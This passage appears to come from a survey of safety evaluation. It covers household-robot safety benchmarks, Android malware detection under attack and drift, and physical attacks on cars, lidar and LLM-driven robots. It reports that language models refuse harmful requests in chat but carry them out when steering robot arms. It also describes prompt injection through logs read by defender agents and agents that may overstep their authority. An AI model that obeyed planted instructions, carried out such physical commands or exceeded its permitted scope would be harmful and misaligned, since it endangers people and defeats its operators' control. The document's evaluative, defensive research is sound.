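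A limit on average cost is a weak safety guarantee. In Safety Gym's standard setting, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, and the limit is 25. A robot that takes no unsafe steps in 39 episodes but is unsafe at every step of the fortieth has an average cost of exactly 25, so it passes. The cost also ignores severity. A robot that brushes against an object for ten steps incurs ten times the cost of one that hits it hard for one step.

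Developers can weight serious harm more heavily, or limit the probability of harm in each task instead of the average harm. Even so, a robot with a one-in-a-thousand chance of hurting someone per task, doing 50 tasks a day, would hurt someone about every 20 days. A runtime safeguard such as a control barrier function is stricter because it checks every movement, but it only works if someone has specified which movements are dangerous. Safety Gym also counts safety violations during training, which matters for a robot that keeps learning in its user's home, where even its first mistake can hurt someone.

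### Recognising a dangerous instruction

Nobody can specify every household danger as a penalty or a minimum distance. Bleach, for example, is more dangerous in a drinking glass than in a bucket. In many newer robots, a language model turns an instruction such as "tidy the kitchen" into a series of steps. Several benchmarks test whether that model recognises dangerous steps or scenes.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV, a benchmark from researchers at Google DeepMind that asks models whether an action would be acceptable. The questions draw on real scenes and hospital reports of injuries. The best result was 84.3 percent agreement with human judgment, which a model achieved with the help of written rules that another program had generated. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov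 and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, which adds artificial images and videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe. The model has to notice the change and decide when to step in.

SafeAgentBench (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) has language models plan and carry out 750 ordinary and hazardous tasks in a simulated home. The most cautious system refused only about 10 percent of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions. IS-Bench (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses harmless requests that become dangerous as the robot carries them out. Its 161 scenarios contain 388 risks, and the score depends on whether the robot takes each precaution at the right moment. A robot that turns off the stove an hour after cooking fails, even if the kitchen looks safe at the end. When prompted to think about safety step by step, the models took better precautions but often failed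 to complete the task.

These scores come from models of 2024 and 2025. Newer models may well do better, but they will probably still have to trade caution against usefulness. As in malware detection, most alarms are false because real danger is rare. If one instruction in a thousand is dangerous and the robot wrongly refuses 5 percent of the harmless ones, it refuses about 50 harmless instructions for every dangerous one. The tests also judge the robot's plan, while the harm depends on how the robot carries it out. A model may correctly plan to pass a knife handle first, but the arm it controls may still turn the knife the wrong way round. A person who wants to misuse the robot can also rephrase a refused instruction until it works, and a fixed list of tasks doesn't test for this.

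### Changes of light, camera, wording and position

The robots' movements are often fragile. LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, is a common test for vision-language-action models, and the best models complete more than 90 percent of its tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven aspects of the tasks, including lighting, camera angle, the wording of instructions and the position of objects. Modest changes to the camera angle or the robot's starting posture reduced success from 95 percent to below 30 percent.

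Rewording the instructions did little harm to performance, but further tests showed that this was because the models tended to ignore the instructions and do whatever the scene had called for during training. Such a robot looks robust when a user rephrases "pick up the cup", but it may also ignore her when she asks it to put down the knife. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *LIBERO-PRO* that success fell from over 90 percent to zero under their combination of changes. Some models kept making the same grasping movement after the researchers had replaced the target with an unrelated object.

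Memorisation is the likely explanation. It would also explain why Peng and colleagues, who used LIBERO too, could easily recognise training demonstrations from a model's movements. If so, reducing memorisation would help with both privacy and robustness, which usually conflict. The obvious remedy is more varied training data, which is the reason for collecting data from many homes.

### How well simulation predicts real robots

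Nearly all of these results come from simulators. SIMPLER, by Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), tests how far such results can be trusted. The researchers rebuilt real test scenes in simulation, matched the way the arm responds to commands and placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects. They ran the same models in both settings and found a strong correlation between simulated and real success. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, by Zhang and colleagues (2025), also reports a strong correlation for soft objects such as rope and plush toys.

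Simulations and real experiments agree less closely on which disturbances cause trouble. FLAME builds on The Colosseum, a collection of simulated tasks that changes colours, lighting and other features of a scene. Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared The Colosseum's results with similar changes in real experiments and found that the simulation explained about 61 percent of the variation (R² = 0.614).

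A correlation is enough for choosing the better of two models but not for a safety claim, because a simulator that overestimates every model's success rate by 20 percentage points would still rank them perfectly. These comparisons also measure only task success, so they don't show that a simulator can predict how often or how hard a robot bumps into someone.

Contact force is the largest omission in all these tests. Standards limit how hard a robot may press against different parts of the body, but a FLAME score is the same whether the arm closes the box gently or slams it. Measuring force is feasible. AIRLab's *MADROB + BEAST* describes a door and a shopping trolley with built-in sensors that record measurements such as how hard a robot pulls on the handle. However, tests on a door don't reproduce trapped fingers or a person flinching.

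In existing tests with real people, the participants know what to expect. CORSMAL's *Human-to-Robot Handovers*, a benchmark in which a person hands the robot a container, requires participants to use one hand, and always the same one. For the competition phase of a 2026 handover contest, CORSMAL takes its volunteers from the other competing teams and requires informed consent and compliance with data protection law. These rules are sensible for an experiment. But unlike people who build robots, who know when to let go of the cup, a visiting grandchild may grab the robot's arm, run behind it or pull the cup back, and will not have signed a consent form for the cameras.

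## Benchmarks for machine learning in cyber defence

Malware researchers can test detectors on real malicious programs, so they depend less on simulators than robot researchers do. In the 2010s they published excellent results on such programs, but many of these results did not reliably predict how well a detector would handle malware that appeared later. ELSA's malware benchmark is partly an attempt to avoid the errors that led to those results.

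### Why early results misled

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why hardly anyone used machine learning to detect intrusions in working computer networks, despite extensive academic research. They mainly argued that finding attacks differs fundamentally from the tasks machine learning does well. A program that recommends books looks for customers who resemble earlier customers, and a bad suggestion does almost no harm. An intrusion detector often has to pick out activity unlike anything in its training data, and its errors can have serious consequences.

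Ordinary network traffic is also so varied that most unusual activity is harmless. If a company moves its backups to a new provider, it suddenly sends huge amounts of data to an unfamiliar address at night, much as a thief would. Sommer and Paxson list this *semantic gap* between "unusual" and "hostile" among the difficulties, along with evaluation itself.

Android malware looked like an easier problem, with published scores of up to 0.99 out of 1. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argue that two kinds of bias commonly inflated such scores. They retested three published detectors on 129,000 apps from a period of more than three years. The score in question, F1, is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the *precision*, which is the share of alarms that are right:

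F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

*Spatial bias* arises when the test contains an unrealistic share of malware. A detector that catches 78 percent of malware and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless apps has an F1 of 0.87 if half the test apps are malicious, but only 0.56 if 1 percent are. This is the base-rate effect that Axelsson described, and it means a researcher can raise the score just by adding more malware to the test.

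*Temporal bias* arises when the training data include apps newer than some of those in the test. Suppose a researcher shuffles three years of apps, trains a detector on one half and tests it on the other. A new family of password stealers appears in the third year in 40 versions, of which about 20 end up in the training half. The detector then easily recognises the other 20. In real use, it would have had to classify the first version without training on any of the family. The shuffled test also includes apps from the first year, which the detector classifies after training on apps from the third.

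A less obvious form of the error occurs when the malware comes from an old collection and the harmless apps are recent. A detector can then score very well just by learning to recognise old apps. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore set three rules for experiments. The training apps must be older than the test apps, harmless and malicious apps must come from the same period, and the test set must contain a realistic share of malware.

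These errors also occurred outside Android research. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) examined 30 papers from leading security conferences over ten years and found widespread pitfalls in design, implementation and evaluation. Its experiments showed how individual pitfalls can produce unrealistic performance. Peer reviewers evidently missed them, perhaps because a temporally biased experiment looks like good practice. Textbooks recommend shuffling data before splitting them, which is reasonable when the subjects do not change to avoid a classifier, as with photographs of cats.

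### ELSA's contest

ELSA ran its benchmark as a contest at the SaTML conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, held in Denmark on 9–11 April 2025 according to ELLIS's *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*. The organisers, Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, describe Android malware detectors as a first line of defence with two known weaknesses: their performance decays quickly as apps change, and slight alterations to malware can defeat them. Because of these weaknesses, detectors must be constantly retrained on newly labelled apps, and the organisers wanted to encourage designs that need less retraining.

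The winners' paper, *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025), gives the fullest account of the results. All entrants trained their detectors on the same 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, nine tenths of them harmless. The test apps date from 2020 to 2022, so no detector could train on apps from the test period.

There were three tracks:

- **Feature-space attack.** The attacker changes up to 25, 50 or 100 of the numbers that describe a malicious app. The detection rate after 100 changes decides the winner.
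- **Problem-space attack.** The attacker alters the app itself, again with up to 100 changed features, and the app has to remain valid. The detection rate afterwards decides the winner.
- **Drift.** Nobody attacks. The detectors judge four successive sets of 25,000 apps, which become steadily newer.

For the two attack tracks, the test set contains 5,000 harmless and 1,250 malicious apps. A detector qualifies only if its false positive rate is at most 1 percent, or 50 false alarms. Without this limit, an entrant could withstand every attack by flagging every app. The drift track has no such limit, but false alarms lower a detector's F1 score.

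The labels are less certain than these exact figures suggest. They come from VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 commercial virus scanners on a file. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an app in ELSA's data counts as harmless if no scanner flagged it and as malicious if more than ten did. The benchmark leaves out apps flagged by one to ten scanners, which include many that experts would disagree about. Malware that every scanner missed counts as harmless, so a detector that caught it would lose points. The scores therefore measure agreement with existing products on fairly clear cases, which is probably an easier task than screening every app submitted to an app store.

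### What the detectors read

Every entrant in the feature-space track had to use the features of DREBIN, a detection method from 2014 that examines an app without running it. DREBIN reads the app's manifest, which declares its components and needs, and records the hardware the app uses, the permissions it requests, its components and the system messages it responds to. It also reads the code and records restricted and suspicious function calls, network addresses and the permissions the app actually uses. Each item becomes a yes-or-no feature. The ELSA training apps contain 1,461,078 different items, and any one app lacks nearly all of them.

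The DREBIN baseline gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of those present and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. The other main baseline, SecSVM, does the same but spreads the weight more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features to avoid detection. If a detector relies mostly on five features, for example, the attacker has to change only those five.

Two other entries were designed to cope with change over time. SVM-CB limits the weight of features whose usefulness fluctuates from year to year. C-PCT is a neural network that learns from new data in stages, and its training encourages each new version to match the previous version's correct outputs.

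The table combines the results that Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report. The columns with percentages show how much malware each detector caught.

| Detector | False alarms among 5,000 harmless apps | No attack | 25 feature changes | 50 feature changes | 100 feature changes | Attack on the real app | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 49 | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% | 77.7% (not an official entry) | 0.782 |
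| SecSVM | 22 | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 11.7% | 0.771 |
| SVM-CB | 41 | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 0.760 |
| C-PCT | 20 | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 35.8% | 0.616 |
| DREBIN | 18 | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% | 3.8% | 0.793 |

Even with no attack, the best detector missed more than one malicious app in five. The one-percent limit on false alarms is one reason, and the age of the training data is probably another.

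### The feature-space attack

The organisers' attack is a *genetic algorithm*, a search method that imitates breeding. It starts with many random sets of changes, mostly drawn from features that are common in harmless apps, and gets the detector's malware score for each altered version. It keeps the sets with the lowest scores, mixes them, changes them slightly at random and repeats the process. The attacker knows which features the detector uses and can query it any number of times, but doesn't know its internal workings. The attack can add some kinds of feature but not remove them, because removing them would probably break the app.

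The DREBIN baseline caught 966 of the 1,250 malicious apps when they were unaltered, six after 25 changes and none after 100. Although 25 changes are very few in a list of nearly 1.5 million features, they are enough because the baseline only adds up weights, which makes it vulnerable to padding.

DeepTrust caught 19.9 percent of the altered apps, 3.66 times SecSVM's 5.4 percent, so the abstract of its paper correctly gives its lead over the next-best competitor as "up to 266%". That lead is much too large to be chance in a sample of 1,250, but the relative gain is so large mainly because the competitors caught almost nothing. DeepTrust still missed 1,001 of the 1,250 altered apps, so an attacker who can make these 100 changes gets four out of five malicious apps past the best entry.

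DeepTrust also raised 49 false alarms on a sample of 5,000 harmless apps, where the limit was 50. With a sample of that size, its underlying false positive rate could plausibly be between about 0.7 and 1.3 percent, so a different sample might have disqualified it. SecSVM raised fewer than half as many false alarms. A detector that flags more apps generally catches more altered malware, so part of DeepTrust's lead may come from raising almost as many false alarms as the limit allowed. A fairer comparison would set every detector to the same false positive rate before the attack.

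### How DeepTrust's cascade works

DeepTrust consists of two neural networks of the same design that its developers trained differently. Both used *adversarial training*, in which the training program repeatedly alters the apps to confuse the network and then trains it to classify them correctly. For the first network, the program altered up to 100 features and reused each batch of apps ten times. The second had milder training, with up to 75 changes and two uses of each batch.

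The first network was also trained on softened labels. Each label was the average of the true label (1 for malware, 0 for harmless) and a simpler model's score. If the simpler model gave a malicious app a score of 0.6, the network's target was 0.8. This was meant to keep the network from becoming overconfident, because small changes to the input more easily flip an overconfident classifier's decision.

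A new app then goes through these steps:

1. If the first network gives it a score of at least 0.78, the system reports malware.
2. If not, and the second network gives it at least 0.5, the system also reports malware.
3. If both scores are below those limits, an anomaly detector trained on harmless apps decides what happens next. Either the second network's low score stands and the app passes, or the app goes back to the first network.
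4. In that last case, a score of 0.5 from the first network is enough for an alarm.

On its own, the first network caught 80.2 percent of unaltered malware, but its false positive rate of 1.7 percent, or 85 false alarms, would have broken the contest's rules. Raising its limit to 0.78 removes many of these false alarms, and the second network recovers some of the malware that the higher limit would miss. After 25 changes to the malware, the first network alone caught 47.0 percent, slightly more than the whole system's 43.3 percent. After 100 changes, the first network caught only 12.4 percent and the second 4.3 percent, while the two together caught 19.9 percent.

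Many systems combine networks by averaging their scores, but then one network's low score can offset another's high one. In the cascade, either network can flag an app as malware. Suppose an altered app scores 0.2 on the first network and 0.7 on the second. The average is 0.45, below the detection threshold of 0.5, but the cascade flags the app at the second step. The cascade works only if the networks make different mistakes, so Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues trained them differently.

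They tested the idea by combining an ordinary network with each of four hardened ones. The network whose scores agreed least with the ordinary one's produced one of the best cascades. After 25 changes to the malware, it caught 31.4 percent by itself, 40.1 percent in a cascade and 21.3 percent when the researchers averaged the two networks' scores. These figures support the argument against averaging, but the cascade also raised the most false alarms, with 83 against 53 for the single network and 26 for the average. Another pair provides better evidence for the cascade, though the gain is modest. The cascade raised fewer false alarms than the single network (60 against 78), and it caught slightly less malware after 25 changes but more after 50 and 100.

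### Would it survive another attack?

The cascade may also protect malware detection in a less dependable way. The attacker receives one score and can't tell which network produced it. Suppose the attacker's changes gradually lower the first network's score from 0.95 to 0.79. One more change lowers it to 0.77, and the system then returns the second network's score, which might be 0.90. Because the returned score has risen, the genetic algorithm may discard the change that defeated the first network. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues regard this confusion as an advantage, and it is one against this particular search.

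But an attacker who knows about the cascade need not follow the returned score. The developers published their code, so an attacker can study the design and plan for both networks together. If attacks fail only because the score misdirects their search, the detector is less secure than its results suggest. The paper reports no attack designed specifically for the cascade, which is the most important missing test. The developers also chose their training settings by measuring detection after 25, 50 and 100 changes, the same numbers used in the contest. This is legitimate in a contest, but it makes the result a weaker predictor of how the detector would perform against a different kind of attack.

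In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a program to learn from experience which alterations to make and when to try them on a detector. It succeeded in 78.8 percent of attempts on average across seven Android detectors, although it saw only the detector's verdict, not its score. This condition is stricter than the one in ELSA's contest, and it removes the score, which is the signal that DeepTrust's cascade makes confusing.

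When McFadden and colleagues used the new attack for adversarial training, the success rates of both that attack and an older one fell below 17 percent. Training against the older attack left the detector more than five times as vulnerable to the new one. The detector also became less robust as attackers gained alterations that the defender had not used in training. A detector hardened against one attack can therefore do very well in a benchmark that uses that attack and badly elsewhere.

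DeepTrust is not among the seven detectors, and no one appears to have published an independent attack on it. Its results so far come from its developers' paper and the contest's attacks.

An earlier contest at Microsoft had a stronger design in this respect, because human attackers can study an unusual defence and adapt to it, while a fixed genetic algorithm treats every entry alike. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes PEberus, the winner of the contest's defenders' challenge, which withstood a variety of attacks from independent attackers. PEberus combined several dissimilar models with a *stateful defence*, which takes earlier queries into account and so could notice someone repeatedly submitting the same program with small changes. With human attackers, however, two defenders may face opponents of different skill, which makes their scores harder to compare.

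### Attacks on working apps

In the problem-space track, the organisers changed the apps themselves, for example by adding a permission or disguising the name of a component. They first tested each possible change and kept only those that did not damage the app or prevent it from being rebuilt. The search had to create a new app for every attempt, which takes far more computing.

DeepTrust caught 77.7 percent of the altered apps, only eight fewer than before the attack. C-PCT came next with 35.8 percent, so DeepTrust's rate was 117 percent higher (the 217 percent in the paper's introduction is an error). DeepTrust was not an official entry in this track.

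With up to 100 features changed, the feature-space attack cut DeepTrust's detection from 78 to 20 percent, while the attack on real apps hardly affected it. For the DREBIN baseline, the two attacks were almost equally damaging. Perhaps working apps can't have the combinations of features that defeat DeepTrust, or perhaps such apps exist and the search failed to find them. The score would be the same in either case, so a stronger attack is needed to tell which explanation is right.

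Stronger attacks on real apps now exist. Scano and colleagues, who include two of the contest's organisers, Sotgiu and Biggio, tested theirs on ELSA's data. They chose 100 malicious apps that the detectors had caught and allowed at most 40 queries for each:

| Detector | DroidBreaker evades it | After allowing for broken apps | The earlier attack AdvDroidZero evades it | After allowing for broken apps |
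|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 96% | 88% | 31% | 18% |
| SecSVM | 95% | 87% | 33% | 19% |
| APIGraph | 85% | 78% | 30% | 17% |

APIGraph groups functions that do similar things, so replacing one function with a similar one has less effect. A researcher who used only the older attack would have concluded that all three detectors are fairly robust, but all three usually fail against the newer one. A benchmark score for robustness depends on the attack as much as on the detector, and it can only fall as attacks improve. Scano and colleagues did not test DeepTrust, so it is unknown whether its 77.7 percent would hold up.

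The correction for broken apps is needed because an altered app must still do its damage, and earlier attack studies often checked only whether it installed and started. Scano and colleagues ran the original and altered versions on a physical phone and compared the functions that each one called. By this test, 46 of 50 apps from their own attack still worked, but only 28 of 50 from AdvDroidZero did. Before Scano and colleagues repaired it, the code for an influential attack from 2020 built only 4 of 100 altered apps, and none of those 4 ran properly.

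Attack studies can therefore exaggerate the danger, much as detection studies exaggerate the protection. The corrected success rates are estimates, since Scano and colleagues multiplied each original rate by the share of working apps in a sample of 50. Their attack could also make up to 300 alterations per app, more than ELSA's contest allows. Neither caveat is nearly enough to account for the three detectors' poor results.

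### Drift

In the drift track, the contest scores each detector by its *area under time*, a measure from Pendlebury and colleagues. It is the average height of the curve that joins the F1 scores from successive periods. If the four scores are a, b, c and d, then

area under time = (a/2 + b + c + d/2) / 3

A detector whose score falls from 0.90 to 0.80, 0.75 and then 0.70 gets a summary score of 0.783, about the same as one that stays at 0.78 throughout, so the summary score doesn't show the decline. A buyer should prefer the steady detector, because the other is already down to 0.70 and probably still falling.

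The plain DREBIN baseline scored highest at 0.793, ahead of DeepTrust at 0.782. SVM-CB, which was designed for drift, scored only 0.760. C-PCT came last at 0.616, although it was the best official entry in the attack on real apps. A version of DREBIN with fewer features also did worse than the baseline, scoring 0.687.

In this small group, hardening a detector against attacks did not help against drift. The detector that failed completely under attack lost the least performance under drift. But DeepTrust also lost little, which shows that hardening need not make a detector degrade much faster.

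Detectors age partly because most can process only features that existed when they were trained. Many use only 10,000 selected features. Herzog and colleagues, who built the Android detector MalSets, also found that in a collection of 224,965 Google Play apps, such a list covered 28 percent of a typical app's features in the training year and 27 percent later. These detectors have no entry for a new web address or component name, whereas MalSets can process both.

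Regular retraining can reduce the effects of drift. Since experts can't label every new app, many developers use *active learning*, in which the detector selects a few informative cases, such as its least confident predictions, for an expert to label. This helps, but *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the work by Pendlebury and colleagues, reports that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time. One good year is therefore not enough evidence in a safety case that the update process works. The safety case needs results for each period, and ideally a rule for what to do when performance falls.

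Retraining can also undo protection against attack. When McFadden and colleagues used active learning to retrain hardened detectors, the detectors regained the performance they had lost to drift but became easier to evade, apparently because detectors don't learn from ordinary new apps what they learn from adversarial training. A combined procedure that addresses drift and attack together preserved both performance and robustness. ELSA's contest can't reveal this conflict between adapting to drift and resisting attack, because it tests the two separately and does not let detectors retrain between periods.

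MalSets has an advantage here because its structure prevents added features from lowering the score, and retraining changes only the weights. Herzog and colleagues tested it over 30 months with regular retraining, and under attack it kept the highest F1 of the detectors they compared. However, ELSA's attack on real apps and DroidBreaker both include disguises, which this protection doesn't cover.

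Other researchers are extending these tests. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) studies attacks and drift together across more than a decade of Android apps, using features from both the apps' code and their behaviour when run. *McNdroid* (2026) provides a newer drift benchmark that uses several kinds of data about each app. Such updates matter because ELSA's newest test apps are from 2022, so doing well on them in 2026 shows only that a detector can handle malware that is at least four years old.

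### Language-model agents as defenders

A malware detector classifies a file as malicious or harmless, and a person or a simple rule decides what to do about it. Security teams can now hand more of the work to *agents*, programs in which a language model plans steps, runs commands and reads the results. Testing an agent requires more than a collection of labelled files, because its answer may depend on which data it selects to examine.

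CyberSOCEval and ExCyTIn-Bench test incident analysis, which means working out from logs and reports what an intruder did. A tester who stages the intrusion knows the right answers, such as which account the intruder stole first, and can score the agent automatically. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, tested finding and repairing flaws in software. Repairs are comparatively easy to judge, because the tester can check that the input that used to crash the program no longer does so and that the program still passes its other tests. The second check is needed because an agent could otherwise stop the crash by deleting the flawed function.

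A *cyber range* is a simulated network on which people or agents can practise without endangering a real one. The UK AI Security Institute used one in 2026. A range is like a closed-loop driving test, because an early mistake affects everything the agent faces afterwards. If an agent resets the wrong password, for example, the intruder stays in the network. However, a simulated network rarely has the forgotten servers, undocumented exceptions and impatient users of a real company.

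All these tests mainly measure skill, which is not evidence of safe conduct. Suppose an agent detects an intruder on a hospital network and shuts down the infected server within a minute. It would get full marks on a cyber range that scores speed of containment. But if the server also delivers medication orders to the wards, the agent may have done more harm than the intruder. Finding a flaw takes the same skill as exploiting it, so a higher-scoring agent can be more dangerous if it goes beyond its task. Test agents have already reached real systems.

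A benchmark score can't show how often an agent will overstep its authority unless the test gives the agent a reason to. A tester could place the quickest solution on a machine that the instructions put off limits, then count how often the agent goes there. The test needs many runs because, by the formula for failure-free testing, even 300 runs without a violation support only the claim that violations occur in fewer than one run in a hundred. An agent that handles 50 incidents a day could still overstep its authority about every other day.

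An intruder can also try to control the agent. Logs contain text that outsiders wrote, such as file names and emails, and an intruder can hide instructions there in the hope that the language model will follow them. An agent may score very well on logs without hidden instructions and still be easy to mislead this way. This could do more harm than deceiving a virus scanner, which would miss a file, because the agent may use its own access to switch off the company's protection. A runtime safeguard that restricts which machines and commands the agent can use would limit the damage.

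## Attack experiments on real vehicles, robots and security products

ELSA's malware contest tested detectors on their own, but a real attacker must also get past the product's other defences. Researchers have therefore tried to fool whole systems, including cars on sale to the public, robot arms and a working phishing filter. Many weaknesses found in the laboratory disappear in these tests, but a few turn out to be more serious than they appeared there.

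### Altered traffic signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt and colleagues altered real road signs so that neural networks misclassified them from various distances and angles. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that, in one stationary laboratory test, a network classified a stop sign with stickers on it as a speed limit 45 sign.

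These networks were classifiers, which name the sign in a picture that shows little else, whereas a car needs a detector, which finds the sign in a whole street scene. Three months later, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that common detectors still recognised such signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported attacks that consistently succeeded against one commercial car in real driving conditions, though results from a single car are weak evidence about others.

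Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 bestselling in the United States. They used three published methods to try to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cars. Because carmakers keep their sign-recognition models secret, they designed each alteration on one of two public models. One car recognised both kinds of sign and the other three recognised one kind each, which gave 30 combinations of method, public model, car and sign. The researchers ran each combination three times and counted the attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

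The attack worked every time in two of the 30 combinations and never in the other 28. Both successful combinations targeted the stop-sign recognition of the same car, whose speed-limit recognition was never fooled. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with the average of 51.6 percent that the original papers had reported against unfamiliar models.

Those earlier figures also did not predict which method would work. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8 percent, failed in all 30 of its runs, although its developers had reported fooling an unnamed commercial car. Eykholt and colleagues' method had the lowest reported rate, 18.9 percent, but was one of the two that defeated a car built at least five years after its publication.

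Each combination was tested only three times. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight, so some of the 28 failures may be luck. All the tests took place at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, on the roof of a car park. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too generous, because they counted all the sales of five brands but tested only one model from each of four brands.

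### Why remembering signs helps

Memory seems to be part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted to the missing sign, whereas ordinary tracking software drops an object after about three seconds.

To hide a sign from a car with such a memory, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could register the sign. To make the car register a false sign, it has to work only once. Suppose there are n such moments, and the attack works at each with probability p, independently of the others. Then

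chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5 and ten moments, hiding succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, and planting fails about as rarely. The real difference is smaller, because an alteration that fools the car at 20 metres will probably fool it at 19 metres too. Still, when Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of earlier hiding attacks to allow for memory, some success rates of 50 to 90 percent fell to 6.6 percent or less, even though the attackers had full knowledge of the model.

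However, memory can't be the whole explanation, because the only car without it withstood every attack and the car that missed the stop signs has it.

The prediction about false signs has held up so far. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that false signs fooled the tested commercial systems in 97 percent of runs, with ten runs per scenario. A run counted as a success when the false sign appeared on the car's display, so the result does not show that a car would brake or that a driver would believe the display.

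A detector's mistake may also have no effect on how the car drives. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three attacks on four detectors, together with the tracking, planning and control software that a car would use. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) reports that, in these tests, an attack could make the detector miss an object more than 70 percent of the time and still not change what the vehicle did. But the 2023 paper also presents a new attack on the whole system, based on these findings, so the failure of older attacks is weak evidence that a car is secure.

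### Interference with cameras and lidar

Some physical tests are less realistic because they don't use full-size vehicles. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66 to 73 percent for a camouflage that hides vehicles from detectors, but its physical tests used a 1:18 scale model.

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) examines tampering with a car's camera, which distorts the car's estimates of distance under certain lighting. Unlike an altered sign, which affects every car that passes it, the tampering affects only one car, but does so wherever that car goes. The attacker needs access to the car, and the owner can look for the damage, so regular camera inspection is a plausible defence.

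Lidar has received more attention because many self-driving vehicles depend on it. Most earlier demonstrations of laser interference took place in controlled settings. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built a system for attacking moving vehicles. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, they report that it can hide objects even from newer lidars with protective features. The paper's full title includes the phrase "high speed and long distance", but when the researchers hid objects from a vehicle running self-driving software, it was travelling at 5 km/h on a closed private road at night. The experiments show that the weakness persists in newer sensors, but they are much weaker evidence that someone could cause a crash on a motorway.

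Interference can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, for three common positioning programs on real ground vehicles. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) note in *D-SLAMSpoof* that earlier attacks often fail in cities and indoors, where the lidar detects many distinctive features. Their own attack works better there. Their defence, which uses motion sensors most vehicles already have, detected the interference and reduced the position error.

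Whether these attacks cause a collision depends on the rest of the vehicle. A 2025 review of sensor attacks, also titled *SoK*, traces each attack through the vehicle's software. For instance, interference that hides an object causes a collision only if the software gives lidar more weight than the other sensors, the interference is almost continuous and the object is close. Reflections can instead create false obstacles, which *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) predicts will cause needless emergency braking.

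### Robots that carry out harmful instructions

Researchers have repeatedly induced robots controlled by language models to act harmfully, and recent tests suggest that this often takes no trick. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven current models five harmful instructions. Most of these sound ordinary and are dangerous only because of the objects involved. For example, one tells the robot to put a can on a burner, and the can is pressurised.

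| How the researchers used the model | Share of harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| A user asks for instructions in writing | 73% |
| The model, told that it controls a robot, writes a plan | 84% |
| The model writes a program for a simulated robot | 25% |
| The model steers a simulated gripper using camera images | 19% |
| The same, with a list of the objects | 18% |
| The model steers a real gripper (six of the seven models) | 18% |

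Naming the objects made no difference, so missing information does not explain the drop in refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, refused every written request but none on the real robot. In the 174 real runs in which a model went ahead with the can, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models cite these dangers in writing. The 18 percent figure can't be generalized to all household instructions because it comes from only five tasks, each with one wording. But the comparison is strong evidence that a model's refusals in chat do little to predict what it will do when controlling a robot arm.

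*SayDo* (2026) describes a task in which a model refused to light a candle every time it was asked in chat but lit it in every simulation. Model providers also run their own safety filters. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 controlled a robot in laboratory tasks, a filter ended at least one of its turns in 42 of 340 episodes, all in the same two tasks.

Limits on movement would have prevented little of this harm. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) points out that the control software in the tests by Sun and colleagues corrects movements that are too fast or out of range but does not check whether the robot should carry out the instruction. An arm can put the can on the burner while moving slowly and precisely. On the real robot, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out 60 of 100 harmful instructions and refused two. Speed and force limits still protect a person from being struck. Nobody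 seems to have published a figure for how many injuries such limits, or an emergency stop, would prevent when a robot follows a harmful instruction.

*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* proposes asking the same model, before the first movement, whether it would carry out the instruction. This check would have stopped all 15 hazardous instructions in the test and flagged none of the harmless ones. By the formula for failure-free testing, 15 out of 15 supports only the claim that the check catches more than about 82 percent of hazardous instructions. The check also runs only once, so it can miss a danger that arises later.

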